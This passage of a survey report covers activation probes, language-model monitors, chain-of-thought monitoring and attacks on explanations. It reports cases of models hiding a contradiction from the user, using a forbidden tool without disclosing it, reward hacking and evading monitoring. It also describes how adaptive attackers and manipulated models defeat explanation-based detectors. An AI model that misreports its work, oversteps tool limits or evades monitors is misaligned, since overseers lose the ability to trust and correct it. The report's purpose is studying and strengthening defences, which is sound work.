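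The researchers, from a company that sells such tools, report that their probes work well outside their training data and catch cases that a language model reading the written reasoning misses. They also found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on which of three open models and three benchmarks they used. They counted copying a solution from memory as reward hacking, and their examples include reasoning about hidden tests, so many of these cases are probably far less serious than stealing an answer key.

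OpenAI monitors its own models in a similar way. According to SecurityWeek, the company's activation classifiers check every token a model produces and pass anomalies to automated investigators. These investigators examine the model's reasoning and tool use for signs of data theft, sabotage or attempts to get around safeguards.

### Readable rules from small concepts

A probe for a broad category such as "cybercrime" has to learn from examples everything the category covers, and its alarm does not show which part of the conversation triggered it. Rozenfeld and colleagues designed GAVEL, which instead detects 23 small concepts and combines them using rules that a person can read and edit. The concepts, called cognitive elements, include making a threat, creating content, discussing tax and telling someone to click on a link.

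For each concept, the developer collects a few hundred short texts that express it and asks the model to revise each one while thinking about the concept. A small neural network learns to recognise the resulting activations. In use, it checks the model's output continuously and records which concepts have appeared in the conversation. The rule for phishing is:

$$\text{create content} \wedge (\text{click} \vee \text{provide} \vee \text{personal information})$$

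where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or". A model that drafts an email asking the recipient to provide a password satisfies the rule. One that only explains what a password is does not, because it isn't creating content that asks for anything. When a rule applies, an analyst can see which concepts satisfied it and at which words. To change the policy, the operator can edit the rule without retraining the detector.

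Rozenfeld and colleagues tested GAVEL on Mistral-7B with nine kinds of misuse, including phishing, racist content and romance scams. GAVEL's average AUROC was 0.99. An ordinary activation classifier with one category per type of misuse reached 0.97, but flagged 7% of harmless conversations on related topics, while GAVEL flagged almost none. Running GAVEL slowed the model by less than 1%. Its rules also worked in Spanish and Mandarin, although all the training texts were in English.

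GPT-4.1 wrote both the harmless conversations and the misuse examples in that test. On harmless conversations from two public collections, GAVEL flagged 0.8% of one and 8.8% of the other. Some rules are very broad, which may partly explain these false alarms. The rule for election propaganda requires only that the model create content and discuss electoral politics, so a neutral article about a vote would satisfy it. The system also stores concepts for the whole conversation, so as a conversation gets longer, unrelated parts are more likely to satisfy a rule together.

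Security teams already share detection rules for network traffic and malware in a similar way. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) reports that the researchers chose Black Hat, a large security conference, to present GAVEL, which is still a research project. GAVEL would be easier to share than most probes, because the texts and rules work for any model and only the detector needs retraining. Even with readable rules, the detector for "making a threat" could learn a surface cue that merely accompanies threats in its training texts.

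### Probes and language models as monitors

The main alternative is to have a second language model read the conversation and judge it. Kramár and colleagues compared their chosen probe with three Gemini models on requests for help with cyberattacks. The overall error in the table uses the weights described above, so it depends heavily on false alarms in ordinary traffic.

| Monitor | Overall error | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Harmless security questions flagged |
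|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 2.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.7% | 55.4% | 41.8% | 25.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.0% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 14.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2% | 13.4% | 33.9% | 6.7% |

The probe was more than 10,000 times cheaper than the language models and almost as accurate overall. It was weakest on attacks that another model had rewritten to disguise them, where it missed twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best arrangement used both. The probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones to the language model:

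$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases} \text{harmless} & \text{if the probe's score} \le \tau_1 \\ \text{the language model's verdict} & \text{if it lies between } \tau_1 \text{ and } \tau_2 \\ \text{harmful} & \text{if it is} \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

Passing 8% of cases from one monitor to the other gave a lower error than either monitor alone, though the uncertainty in these estimates is large. Google has since deployed probes in Gemini to detect cyberattacks.

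Sellers report much smaller savings. Goodfire says its personal-data probes cost between a tenth and a five-hundredth as much as a language-model judge. Its product page, *Large Language Models*, gives a figure of about a ninetieth for a different task, detecting invented facts. One reason for the smaller savings may be that the personal-data probes read a separate model that runs alongside the main one, so the customer has to pay for that model too. This arrangement is useful when the main model's activations are unavailable. Dong and colleagues found that a probe on a small open model could read transcripts from other agents and detect injections about as well as the agents' own probes.

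A probe's false alarms add to the time spent on second checks. At the default threshold, Kale and Vishwanath's standard probe would send about 315,000 of every million tool outputs to a second check, and the improved probe would send about 74,000. If each check takes a second, checking would take about 88 hours with the standard probe and 21 hours with the improved one.

A language model can also output reasons for its judgements, and an operator can give it a new rule in a sentence, whereas a probe needs new examples for each new property. But the language model's judgements need calibration too. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) tested 16 language models on rating the severity of failures in 2,904 coding sessions, and some gave consistently harsher ratings than others. The same failure may get 7 out of 10 from one model and 5 from another.

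Language models are also easier to mislead with wording. GPT-4, given instructions on what to look for, matched GAVEL on undisguised misuse. When Rozenfeld and colleagues disguised the conversations, GPT-4's detection rate fell as low as 12% for one type of misuse, while GAVEL's stayed above 85% for every type. In a test with a model that slipped advertising into medical advice, GAVEL detected 73% of cases and GPT-4 detected 24%. GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one might do considerably better.

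### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many language models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. This self-explanation is in plain language and covers many steps at once, so it avoids most of the problems that attributions have with long tasks.

Monitoring a model's reasoning has caught behaviour that the final answer concealed. In one case that Anthropic describes, Claude Opus 5 faced a multiple-choice question and calculated a result that was not among the options. Its reasoning shows that it tried to guess the expected answer, then left a figure out of its reply because it would have exposed the contradiction. The user saw only a calculation that seemed to support the chosen option. In another case, the model opened a website with a tool that its instructions had ruled out. In its reasoning, the model mentioned the rule and argued that it did not apply,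 but its reply did not mention the violation.

Such reasoning is useful even when it is incomplete, but its absence proves little, because nothing in the way a model produces text guarantees that its chain of thought reflects what determined the answer. Dong and colleagues found that models often wrote nothing about the risk of injection even when a probe could detect it from their activations. Anthropic's analysis of activations similarly found cases in which Claude Opus 5 took account of a possible grader without writing about it. For the forbidden website, Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into sentences. The tool produced text about how a grader might see the action, along with the words "deceptive" and "dishonest". Those sentences also come from a trained model, so they need checking like any other explanation.

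Anthropic reports that unfaithful reasoning became less common in Claude Opus 5, but reasoning that people cannot follow was more common than in Opus 4.8. It also reviewed more than a million training transcripts and found a surprising number in which the model gave a different answer from the one it had reached internally, or stated an uncertain answer with confidence.

*AI models are becoming unknowable* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is more capable than its predecessors but also better at avoiding monitoring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable, partly because monitoring has limits. If a model can control what it writes in its reasoning, a transcript that shows no problems is weaker evidence of good behaviour.

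The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models before release, has studied this more systematically. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI systems might become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026) then tracked the properties that make it possible to catch an agent doing something undesirable, and reported that many are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. It mainly concerns monitors that read an agent's actions and reasoning. Probes do not depend on what the model writes, so they become more valuable if written reasoning becomes less informative, but a developer has to know that they work on the behaviour in question.

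### Too few real incidents

That is hard to establish because almost all the tests above use invented cases. AgentDojo has four simulated applications and reuses the same attacker's account within each, so a probe could partly be recognising an account number. Apollo Research inserted the failures into its coding sessions. The cyberattack requests came from experts or other models.

Real cases are scarce even for a company that monitors its own traffic. Anthropic found attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain fewer than one on average. OpenAI tested a monitor for long-running agents by replaying a small set of situations in which a model had previously taken unwanted actions. This is more realistic than testing on invented attacks, but a small set leaves much uncertainty. For example, a monitor that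 caught all of 20 past incidents could still have a true detection rate as low as 86%, at 95% confidence. The monitor may also do worse on kinds of incidents that nobody has noticed, because the test set can't include them.

Real attacks may also be rarer than the 1% of tool outputs that Kale and Vishwanath assume. If a probe catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of normal outputs, about half of its alarms are correct when 1% of outputs carry an attack, but fewer than one in 100 are correct when only one output in 10,000 does.

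## How reliable explanations are when someone tries to mislead them

In most of the tests described so far, nobody had designed the models or inputs to mislead the person reading the explanation. An attacker has a reason to do so, as does a company that wants a biased model to pass an inspection. Explanations can also be unreliable without interference, which makes deliberate deception harder to notice.

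### Methods that disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One recalled two explanations of the same refused loan that disagreed about whether a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal or against it.

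To measure such conflicts, the researchers compared the $k$ most important features in two explanations $E_a$ and $E_b$:

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a) \cap \text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

A stricter measure, rank agreement, counts a feature only if it has the same position in both rankings. Suppose one method ranks income first, debt second and age third, while another swaps income and debt. Feature agreement is 1, but rank agreement is 1/3.

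Krishna and colleagues tested six explanation methods on four public datasets. For a network that sorts news articles by topic, rank agreement on the 11 most important words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. For photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored patches of the image or single pixels. LIME and Kernel SHAP scored patches and ranked them almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients (which adds up gradients along a path from a neutral image to the real one) and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies) scored single pixels, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.001. Random sampling probably did not cause the disagreements, because the researchers used far more samples than usual or continued until the scores settled.

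Two explanation methods can disagree about which feature mattered most without either being wrong, because they measure different things. Suppose a model computes $3a + b$, and for one input $a$ is exactly average while $b$ is 4 above average. A gradient method gives $a$ a score of 3 and $b$ a score of 1, because a small change in $a$ would affect the output more than the same change in $b$. SHAP gives $a$ a score of 0 and $b$ a score of 4, because only $b$ moved this output away from the average.

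Practitioners have no agreed way to choose between conflicting explanations of a model. When Krishna and colleagues showed people such explanations and asked which they would rely on, in 86% of responses people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, with the developer controlling how much they disagree. Analysts would then see fewer contradictory explanations, but two methods that agree can still both misdescribe the model.

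### Unstable explanations and sanity checks

Methods that rely on random sampling can give different explanations for the same input. In *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications*, researchers explained the same inputs twice with different random seeds. For a detector of malicious PDF files, the two lists of the ten most important features had an average overlap of 0.116 for LIME and 0.170 for SHAP, or between one and two features out of ten. LIME was not much more consistent than chance, since two lists drawn at random from the files' 135 features would share about 0.7 features on average. The overlap was higher for phishing websites, which have only 38 features, at 0.559 for LIME and 0.771 for SHAP.

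Gradient methods returned the same list every time because they involve no sampling. Fixing the random seed also makes SHAP repeatable, but this only hides the variation. Taking more samples reduces it but requires more computation. Anyone who plans to detect tampering by re-explaining stored inputs needs to measure this variation first, or the check will raise alarms when nothing has changed.

Even repeatable explanation methods can react strongly to tiny changes in the input. Many neural networks use units that output zero until their input passes a threshold. For example, a unit might compute $\max(0, 2a - b)$, with $a = 0.5$. If $b$ is 1.01, the output and both gradients are zero. If $b$ falls to 0.99, the output rises by only 0.01, but the gradients jump to 2 for $a$ and −1 for $b$. A large network contains many such thresholds, so a change too small to see can give a photograph a different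 heat map.

A sanity check tests whether an explanation depends on the model at all. One version replaces the trained weights with random ones, which should change the explanation. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, credit such tests with showing that people who judge heat maps by eye may prefer methods that merely look convincing. Another check is whether a heat map highlights something the model ignores. In Adebayo and colleagues' bone-age experiments, heat maps highlighted a hospital tag that the model ignored. A method that passes these checks may still be unfaithful to the model, but failing one is a good reason not to use the method as evidence.

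### What an attacker can manipulate

*SoK: Explainable Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments* (Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024) classifies attacks on explanations by whether the attacker manipulates the input, the model or the whole system that produces predictions and explanations. It also classifies them by what the attacker wants to change.

| Type of attack | Prediction | Explanation | What the victim sees |
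|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation-preserving | Changed | Kept | A wrong answer with a normal-looking explanation |
| Prediction-preserving | Kept | Changed | The usual answer with a misleading explanation |
| Dual | Changed | Changed | A wrong answer with an explanation that points elsewhere |

Researchers have made imperceptible changes to a photograph of a dog that produced a completely different heat map, although the model still answered "dog". In other experiments, attackers could alter only one small region of an image, and that region caused a wrong answer without standing out in the explanation. This directly threatens any defence that looks for an attack in the brightest part of a heat map.

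Manipulating a model can affect all of its explanations at once. Noppel and Wressnegger describe networks that swap the explanations of two classes, and others that show the same chosen explanation for every input. Some behave normally until a trigger appears, then invert the explanation so that the least relevant regions look the most relevant. These networks are about as accurate as unmanipulated ones, so an ordinary accuracy test will not detect them.

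An attacker who controls the whole system has the most freedom, because the explanations don't have to come from the model that makes the decisions. In fairwashing, the explanations make a biased model's decisions look fair. The system's predictions can be exactly those of the biased model, so comparing predictions will not reveal that the explanations come from somewhere else.

The risk depends on who the attacker is. *A View on Vulnerabilites*, by Pachl, Langer and colleagues, reviews more than 70 publications and finds that most attacks on explanations require knowledge of the model's architecture, its weights and the explanation method. Developers, insiders, suppliers and companies under inspection have this knowledge, but an outsider who can only send queries usually doesn't. The review covers work up to March 2024 and found few studies of explanations for text, graphs or time series,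 so the small number of known attacks on these explanations is weak evidence that they are safe.

Developers may also produce misleading explanations by accident. Some train a model to match explanations that a person has approved, such as heat maps that highlight the animal in a photo rather than the background. Noppel and Wressnegger point out that this resembles model manipulation and ask whether the model stops using the background or only learns to produce the approved heat map. A developer can test this by changing the background and running the model again.

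### What robustness means for an explanation

Researchers use "robust explanation" for several different properties. Noppel and Wressnegger put them into a common form:

$$\text{for all } \tilde{x}: \quad \text{restriction}(x, \tilde{x}) \Rightarrow \text{constraint}(x, \tilde{x})$$

Here $x$ is the original input and $\tilde{x}$ a manipulated one. The restriction determines which pairs count, for example only inputs that are close together, or only those with the same predicted class. The constraint limits how much the explanation may change. It can require the two explanations to be identical, to differ by no more than a fixed amount, or to differ in proportion to the change in the input:

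$$d(h(x), h(\tilde{x})) \le K \cdot d(x, \tilde{x})$$

where $h$ is the explanation, $d$ measures distance and $K$ is a constant. (The full definition first allows one explanation to be rescaled, so that only relative scores matter.) If $K$ is 2, an input change of size 0.1 may change the explanation by at most 0.2. A property can hold around one particular input or for all inputs, and proving the first for a few examples does not establish the second.

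No single property of an explanation method protects against every attacker. If similar inputs must have similar explanations, an attacker cannot change the explanation while keeping the prediction. But the same requirement helps an attacker who wants to change the prediction while keeping the explanation. A defender could instead require the explanation to change noticeably whenever the predicted class changes, but this would help an attacker who wants to change both.

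This conflict matters for the detectors that check each input's explanation, because they work only if an attack changes the explanation. A method that gave an altered image nearly the same explanation as the original would be more robust by most of these definitions, but the detector would miss the attack. An operator therefore has to decide whether to use explanations to inform people or to detect attacks, and may need a different method for each.

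Mathematical guarantees exist for only a few cases. For networks built from threshold units like the one above, software can calculate a region around an input where the plain gradient stays constant. Another technique averages over noisy copies of the input and guarantees, with high probability, that the most important features will overlap to a certain degree. Noppel and Wressnegger list extending such guarantees beyond gradient methods as an open problem.

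### Defences

Their map of defences covers both training and operation. Researchers developed many of these defences to counter attacks on predictions, and nobody had measured how most of them affect manipulated explanations.

| Where the defence applies | What the defender does | Evidence for attacks on explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Checks and cleans the examples | No study specific to these attacks |
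| Finished model | Looks for anomalies, or prunes and retrains on clean data | Expected to remove some backdoors; unclear when only the explanations are false |
| Architecture and training | Makes the model respond more smoothly to small changes | Helps mainly with gradient explanations; some versions need much more computation |
| Inputs in use | Cleans or rejects suspicious inputs | Cleaning untested; detectors that rely on explanations may fail |
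| Running model | Tests it again on suspicious inputs collected over time | Little direct evidence |
| Explanation method | Averages over noisy copies or several methods | Harder to fool, but slower |

Combining methods is probably the easiest of these to adopt. Baniecki and Biecek show an example in which an attack falsified an explanation produced by guided backpropagation, while the average of three other methods changed much less. Attacks usually target one method and transfer poorly to others. However, an attacker who knows the defender averages several methods can target all of them, and some existing attacks try to do this. Averaging is also a problem when methods disagree without being attacked, since the average of two conflicting rankings may describe neither.

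### Detectors against informed attackers

An adaptive attack can get past both the model and the detector more often than an ordinary attack, even if it fools the model less often. Suppose an ordinary attack fools a model 95% of the time and a detector catches 90% of the successes, so 9.5% of attempts get through. An adaptive attack might fool the model only 60% of the time, because it also has to evade the detector. If the detector catches just 20% of those successes, 48% of attempts get through. Evaluations should therefore report the share of attempts that defeat both the model and the detector, since either rate alone can be misleading.

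Few explanation-based detectors have been tested against attackers who try to mislead them, and the results are mostly discouraging. In 2019, Nicholas Carlini defeated AmI, a 2018 detector for face-recognition networks that relied on neurons selected with interpretability methods. Februus uses Grad-CAM heat maps to find and remove backdoor triggers, but Noppel and Wressnegger report that attacks on the explanation can bypass it. SentiNet did better in its designers' own tests, but later attacks target the same weakness by keeping a small altered region out of the heat map. Hired testers attacked Anthropic's two-stage system only as a whole, so its good result does not show how well the probe would work alone.

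### Why a very strong detector would be surprising

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that detecting an altered input is not much easier than classifying it correctly, even though a detector only has to flag that something is wrong. The proof concerns classifiers that can also reject an input. Such a classifier is robust on an image if it classifies the original correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every version within a distance $\epsilon$.

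From any such detector, Tramèr constructs a classifier that never rejects anything and is equally robust to changes of half that size:

1. Run the detector on the input. If it accepts the input, use its label.
2. If it rejects the input, search for another input within $\epsilon/2$ that it accepts, and use that label.

Suppose the detector is robust up to a distance of 8 and an attacker has moved an image by 4. The search covers every input within 4 of the altered image. All of these are within 8 of the original, so any that the detector accepts must have the correct label. The original is one of them and the detector accepts it, so there is always a correctly labeled input to find. By the same reasoning, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

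The search would take far too long for a real neural network, so this classifier is impractical. However, it needs no more training data than the detector did, and Tramèr argues that data, more than computing power, seems to limit how robust classifiers can be. A very robust detector would therefore imply a major advance in classification, even if the resulting classifier were slow.

This gives readers a way to check published claims. A detector's robust accuracy is at least

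$$1 - (\text{false alarm rate} + \text{share of attacks missed} + \text{ordinary error rate})$$

For changes up to size 4, one detector for CIFAR-10 had a false alarm rate of up to 20%, missed up to 19% of attacks and had an ordinary error rate of 5%. Together, these figures would give it a robust accuracy of at least 56%. By Tramèr's construction, a classifier could then reach 56% for changes up to size 2, but the best one he knew of reached only 10%. Of the 14 detectors he examined, 12 had results that implied classifiers better than any known at the time. Most had been tested only against fixed attacks, and stronger attacks had already broken several.

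One of the two exceptions used attributions. Its claimed robust accuracy on ImageNet, about 30%, is modest enough to be believable, since existing classifiers already reached 55% against perturbations half as large.

The same calculation helps interpret the results for ML-LOO, the detector that measures how widely attributions spread. On one network, it caught 96% of PGD attacks with a 1% false alarm rate. This is consistent with the calculation if it applies only to PGD. But the same rates against every possible change of the same size would imply a robust accuracy of 95% minus the network's ordinary error rate, which would be hard to believe unless the changes were very small.

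The reduction still allows detectors that work well against a known attack, or against attackers who do not know about the detector. It also allows a detector to handle changes about twice as large as an equally robust classifier can. The best results with mathematical guarantees closely match this. One detector guarantees 37% robust accuracy for changes up to 8/255 of the pixel range, and one classifier guarantees 39% for changes up to 4/255.

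Tramèr's theorem does not cover patches such as those SentiNet looks for, because the usual measure of a patch's size does not behave like a distance. It also applies only to detectors that judge each input separately, so it does not cover an operator who notices hundreds of suspicious queries from one account.

### Guardrails that no attacker can pass

A more general theorem concerns the prompts that people send to language models. Vassilev (2026), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, concludes that no finite set of guardrails is robust to every adversarial prompt. A guardrail here is any rule, filter or monitor that helps decide whether to allow a prompt. He represents guardrails as a checker $C(T, p)$, which returns 1 only if the statement $T$ is true and $p$ is a proof of it that the checker can verify. The theorem states that for any checker there is a true statement $T$ such that

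$$C(T, p) \ne 1 \quad \text{for all } p$$

The proof adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It uses the statement "every program that outputs the prompt $x$ is longer than $n$". Only finitely many programs have length $n$ or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, so the statement is true for infinitely many of them. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one of these prompts. A program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all proofs until it found such a prompt, and output it. The program's length grows only with the logarithm of $n$, so for a large $n$ it is shorter than $n$. This contradicts the verified statement that every program that outputs the prompt is longer than $n$.

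Vassilev also gives a version for real models, which accept prompts of limited length. He notes that the limits are too large for anyone to test every possible prompt.

The statement that the checker cannot verify is about a prompt's complexity, not its harmfulness. A guardrail can also block a prompt without proving anything about it. Blocking every prompt would stop all attacks but make the model useless. The practical conclusion therefore needs the further assumption that guardrails that let useful prompts through will also let some harmful ones through. Vassilev supports this with examples of how ambiguous language hides intent. For instance, "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could come from a historian, a student or a thief. He also cites tests in which prompt attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time.

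His list of guardrails includes anomaly detection and drift detection, so the theorem covers a probe or an explanation signature that screens prompts. But it applies equally to detectors that use no explanations, and so gives no reason to prefer either kind. It also gives no detection rate. A detector that misses one prompt in a billion and a detector that misses half of them both count as not robust to every prompt. Looking for shortcuts in a finished image classifier is a different task, because there is no adversarial prompt to block.

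The proof does not help attackers find a prompt that works. NIST, where Vassilev works, recommends searching for new attacks before others find them, updating the guardrails against each one, and preparing to limit damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make attacks require more resources than attackers have.

### Explanations as evidence for an outsider

Many people have proposed using explanations to check whether AI systems meet the requirements of European data protection law and the EU's AI Act. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* (2025), from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), questions whether explanations computed after training are secure and reliable enough for official assessments of AI products or for consumer protection. Silicon Saxony's *BSI* (2025), a summary of the agency's white paper, lists disagreement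 between methods and the ease of manipulating explanations among the problems.

Both problems are worse when the company under assessment supplies the explanation. In *Post-hoc explanations fail to achieve their purpose in adversarial contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) contrast this with cooperative situations, where the provider and recipient of the explanation want the same thing. A bank that has refused a loan expects the customer to use the explanation to contest the decision, so it has a reason to choose one that is hard to challenge. It may not need to falsify anything, because if six methods rank the factors in the decision six different ways, the bank can publish the ranking that puts income first and the customer's district last.

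BSI accepts that explanations are useful for research and for improving models. Developers who debug their own model have no motive to deceive themselves, and they can discard an explanation that does not help. BIFOLD, a German AI research institute, similarly says in presenting an expert white paper that explanations give developers insights for improving their systems.

This reply is convincing for a developer who controls the data, the model and the explanation software. It is weaker for one who has downloaded a model or bought training data, because the supplier may be the adversary. LIME's top ten features are also no more stable when everyone involved is honest. Developers benefit most from being able to test an explanation, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the markers on chest X-rays and ran the model again.

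An outside assessor with the same access could do this too. Computing the explanations independently would prevent the company from choosing a convenient method or attaching explanations from a different model. Explanations from a model trained to produce false ones could still mislead the assessor, so the assessor would also have to change the inputs and observe the decisions. The assessor also needs to confirm that the company actually uses the model being tested.

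### What published explanations give away

Even an accurate explanation can help an attacker copy the model. The simplest case is a linear model:

$$f(x) = w \cdot x + b, \qquad \nabla f(x) = w$$

A linear model's gradient is its list of weights, so a service that returns gradient explanations reveals all the weights in one query. Larger models take more queries to copy. *SoK*, the 2026 survey of privacy attacks, describes an experiment in which ten gradient queries were enough to copy a small network for handwritten digits with 95% accuracy, while an attacker who received only labels needed 1,000.

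The survey covers 25 studies. Besides copying models, attackers have used explanations to infer whether a person's record was in the training data and to reconstruct private inputs. Some of the reconstruction attacks start from a report the service produced for someone else. For example, an attacker can use their own queries to learn how SHAP values relate to the inputs, then estimate another customer's private details from a stolen report. An operator who stores explanation signatures to track drift should therefore protect them as carefully as the inputs.

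The extra risk from explanations is harder to measure than these examples suggest. Measuring it requires comparing the same attacker with and without the explanations, but many studies also change the attack method. The risk also varies with the type of explanation. In one study, attacks guided by LIME and SHAP copied simple models of tabular data well, but pixel-level explanations of images did not help.

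Operators have good reason to keep detailed explanations internal when they use them for security. Their analysts can still use the explanations, but attackers can't use them to learn more about the model or see which features a detector might notice. Pachl and colleagues describe attackers who use explanations to craft inputs that change the prediction but leave the explanation looking similar. Adding noise to published explanations seems to be a poor substitute, at least in its simple form. In one study in the survey, it changed the accuracy of the copied model by at most 0.65 percentage points.

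Keeping explanations secret only partly protects a model, because an attacker can train a substitute on the service's answers and explain that instead. People affected by a decision also have an interest in knowing the reasons for it, and data protection law encourages organisations to provide them. A lender could tell a refused applicant the two or three main reasons in words and withhold the exact scores. This would probably reveal less about the model than a full list of SHAP values, but the applicant would still have to trust that the lender had chosen the reasons honestly.

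## What risk assessments ask for and where explanations are missing

Organisations usually use a risk assessment to decide how far to rely on a safeguard. A lender that wanted to use explanation signatures against fraud would have to state in its assessment which attacks the signatures should catch, how many they would miss and who would deal with the alerts. The main laws and standards have provisions on explanation, attack detection and monitoring, but mostly in separate clauses with few links between them.

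### The five steps

Suppose a lender uses a model to score loan applications, and some applicants invent details that push their score just above the approval threshold. The lender first identifies the risks, listing this kind of evasion and others, such as poisoned training data. It then analyses each risk by estimating its likelihood and severity, and evaluates the results against limits it set in advance. If a risk is too high, the lender treats it, for example by adding a detector or checking large loans by hand. Finally, it monitors the system and returns to the first step if the estimates no longer hold.

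Elia, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *MQG4AI*, describe much the same process in ISO 14971, a standard for medical devices. They define residual risk as whatever remains after treatment, including any new risks that the safeguards create. For example, staff who trust a detector may check applications less carefully themselves.

Explanations could help at every step. An audit of SHAP values might reveal a shortcut that the lender had not thought to list. Tests of an explanation-based detector provide a detection rate for the risk analysis, and the detector itself is a risk treatment. Attribution drift can show that a risk estimate is out of date.

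### What the main instruments require

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (version 1.0, 2023) is voluntary and has four functions, called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. ISO/IEC 23894 adapts a general risk-management standard to AI. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, and organisations can be certified against it. The EU's AI Act is binding, and its strictest obligations apply to high-risk systems, which include credit-scoring systems.

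Two further documents come from ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and information technology. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) contains 13 security principles that apply from design to end of life. *Explicability and transparency of AI processing* (TS 104 224, 2025) specifies how developers should document and log a system so that others can understand it.

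| Instrument | Explanation | Attacks | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Measure 2.9 | Measure 2.7 | Measure 2.4, Manage 4.1 |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Annex B, as a source of risk when missing | Annex A, under security | Clause 6.6 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Annex C, as an objective | Clause 6.1.2, through the general risk assessment | Clause 9.1, control A.6.2.6 |
| EU AI Act | Articles 13 and 14 | Article 15 | Articles 14 and 72 |
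| EN 304 223 | No principle of its own | Clauses 5.1.3 and 5.2.5 | Clause 5.4.2 |
| TS 104 224 | Clauses 5 and 6 | Annex B, on risks from openness | Clause 6.4.1, through logging |

The NIST framework's section on explainability (3.5) states that explainable systems are easier to debug and monitor. The section on security (3.3) mentions adversarial examples and data poisoning but does not suggest using explanations to find them.

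#### The AI Act

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage risks throughout the system's life. Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output. Under Article 15(5), the provider must take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning and adversarial examples. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance after release, and Article 9 requires the provider to use these data in the risk assessment.

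A lender could therefore meet Article 15 with a detector that uses no explanations, and Article 13 with explanations that nobody checks for signs of attack. Article 14, on human oversight, comes closest to linking the two. It requires that the people who oversee a system be able to notice anomalies and to interpret its output correctly with the tools available, but it leaves the provider to work out whether one tool could serve both purposes.

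The standards that support the Act may keep these requirements separate. Elia and colleagues list ten areas in which the European Commission wants standards, with transparency, record keeping, robustness and cybersecurity as separate areas. Logging could connect them, since one log can hold evidence for several purposes. The draft European standard prEN 18229-1 has one clause on events to log for monitoring by the provider (5.5.5) and another on events that help the deployer monitor the system (5.5.6). According to a catalogue summary, the intended users of another draft logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, include security teams looking for adversarial activity. An operator could log attributions under either standard, but this would probably be optional.

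The timetable has also become less certain. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and Elia and colleagues (2025) write that it takes effect in August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk obligations until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring, and until August 2028 at the latest for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Providers should check the current text of the Act before relying on the 2026 date.

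#### The ETSI documents

TS 104 224 is the only one of these instruments devoted to explanation, but it mainly aims to help a layperson understand a system's purpose, data and processing steps. Clause 6.5 briefly covers XAI methods and singles out only one application as useful, finding spurious patterns in training data, for which it cites Lapuschkin and colleagues' study of the horse photographs. It does not mention using explanations to detect attacks.

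Clause 6.4.1 recommends that a log entry include the time, the software versions, the hardware and the data involved. It does not require the operator to store attributions or activations. An investigator could use the log entry to rerun the model and compute an explanation, provided the operator had kept the exact input and the old version of the model. For a language model, recomputing activations would also require the full conversation and every document the model had processed.

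Annex C describes looking for outliers to find poisoned data. It warns that removing outliers may also remove real variation, and that an attacker can influence opinion by changing what the data emphasise while altering little of the data. Training-data attribution does not require the poisoned examples to look unusual.

The September 2025 draft of ETSI's security standard, EN 304 223, lists 25 related publications but not ETSI's TS 104 224, and TS 104 224 does not list EN 304 223 either. EN 304 223 grew out of a UK government code of practice from January 2025, which recommends monitoring an AI system's internal states where developers and operators think this would help against security threats. This is the closest any of the instruments comes to recommending the probes and activation-based detectors described earlier, although the operator decides whether to use such a method and which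 one.

### What researchers and practitioners do

The evidence suggests that a lender mostly cannot fill the gaps in the standards by following established practice, because research has mostly not connected these activities.

*Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems*, a 2026 survey by Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, covers laws, standards and research on assessing AI risks. One risk classification it describes lists a lack of explainability as a source of unreliability. The OECD treats explainability as a principle of trustworthy AI, and Singapore's voluntary framework includes it among the safeguards a company can choose. One method for financial companies scores a model's explainability alongside its accuracy, fairness and sustainability. None of the methods in the survey uses explanations to detect an attack.

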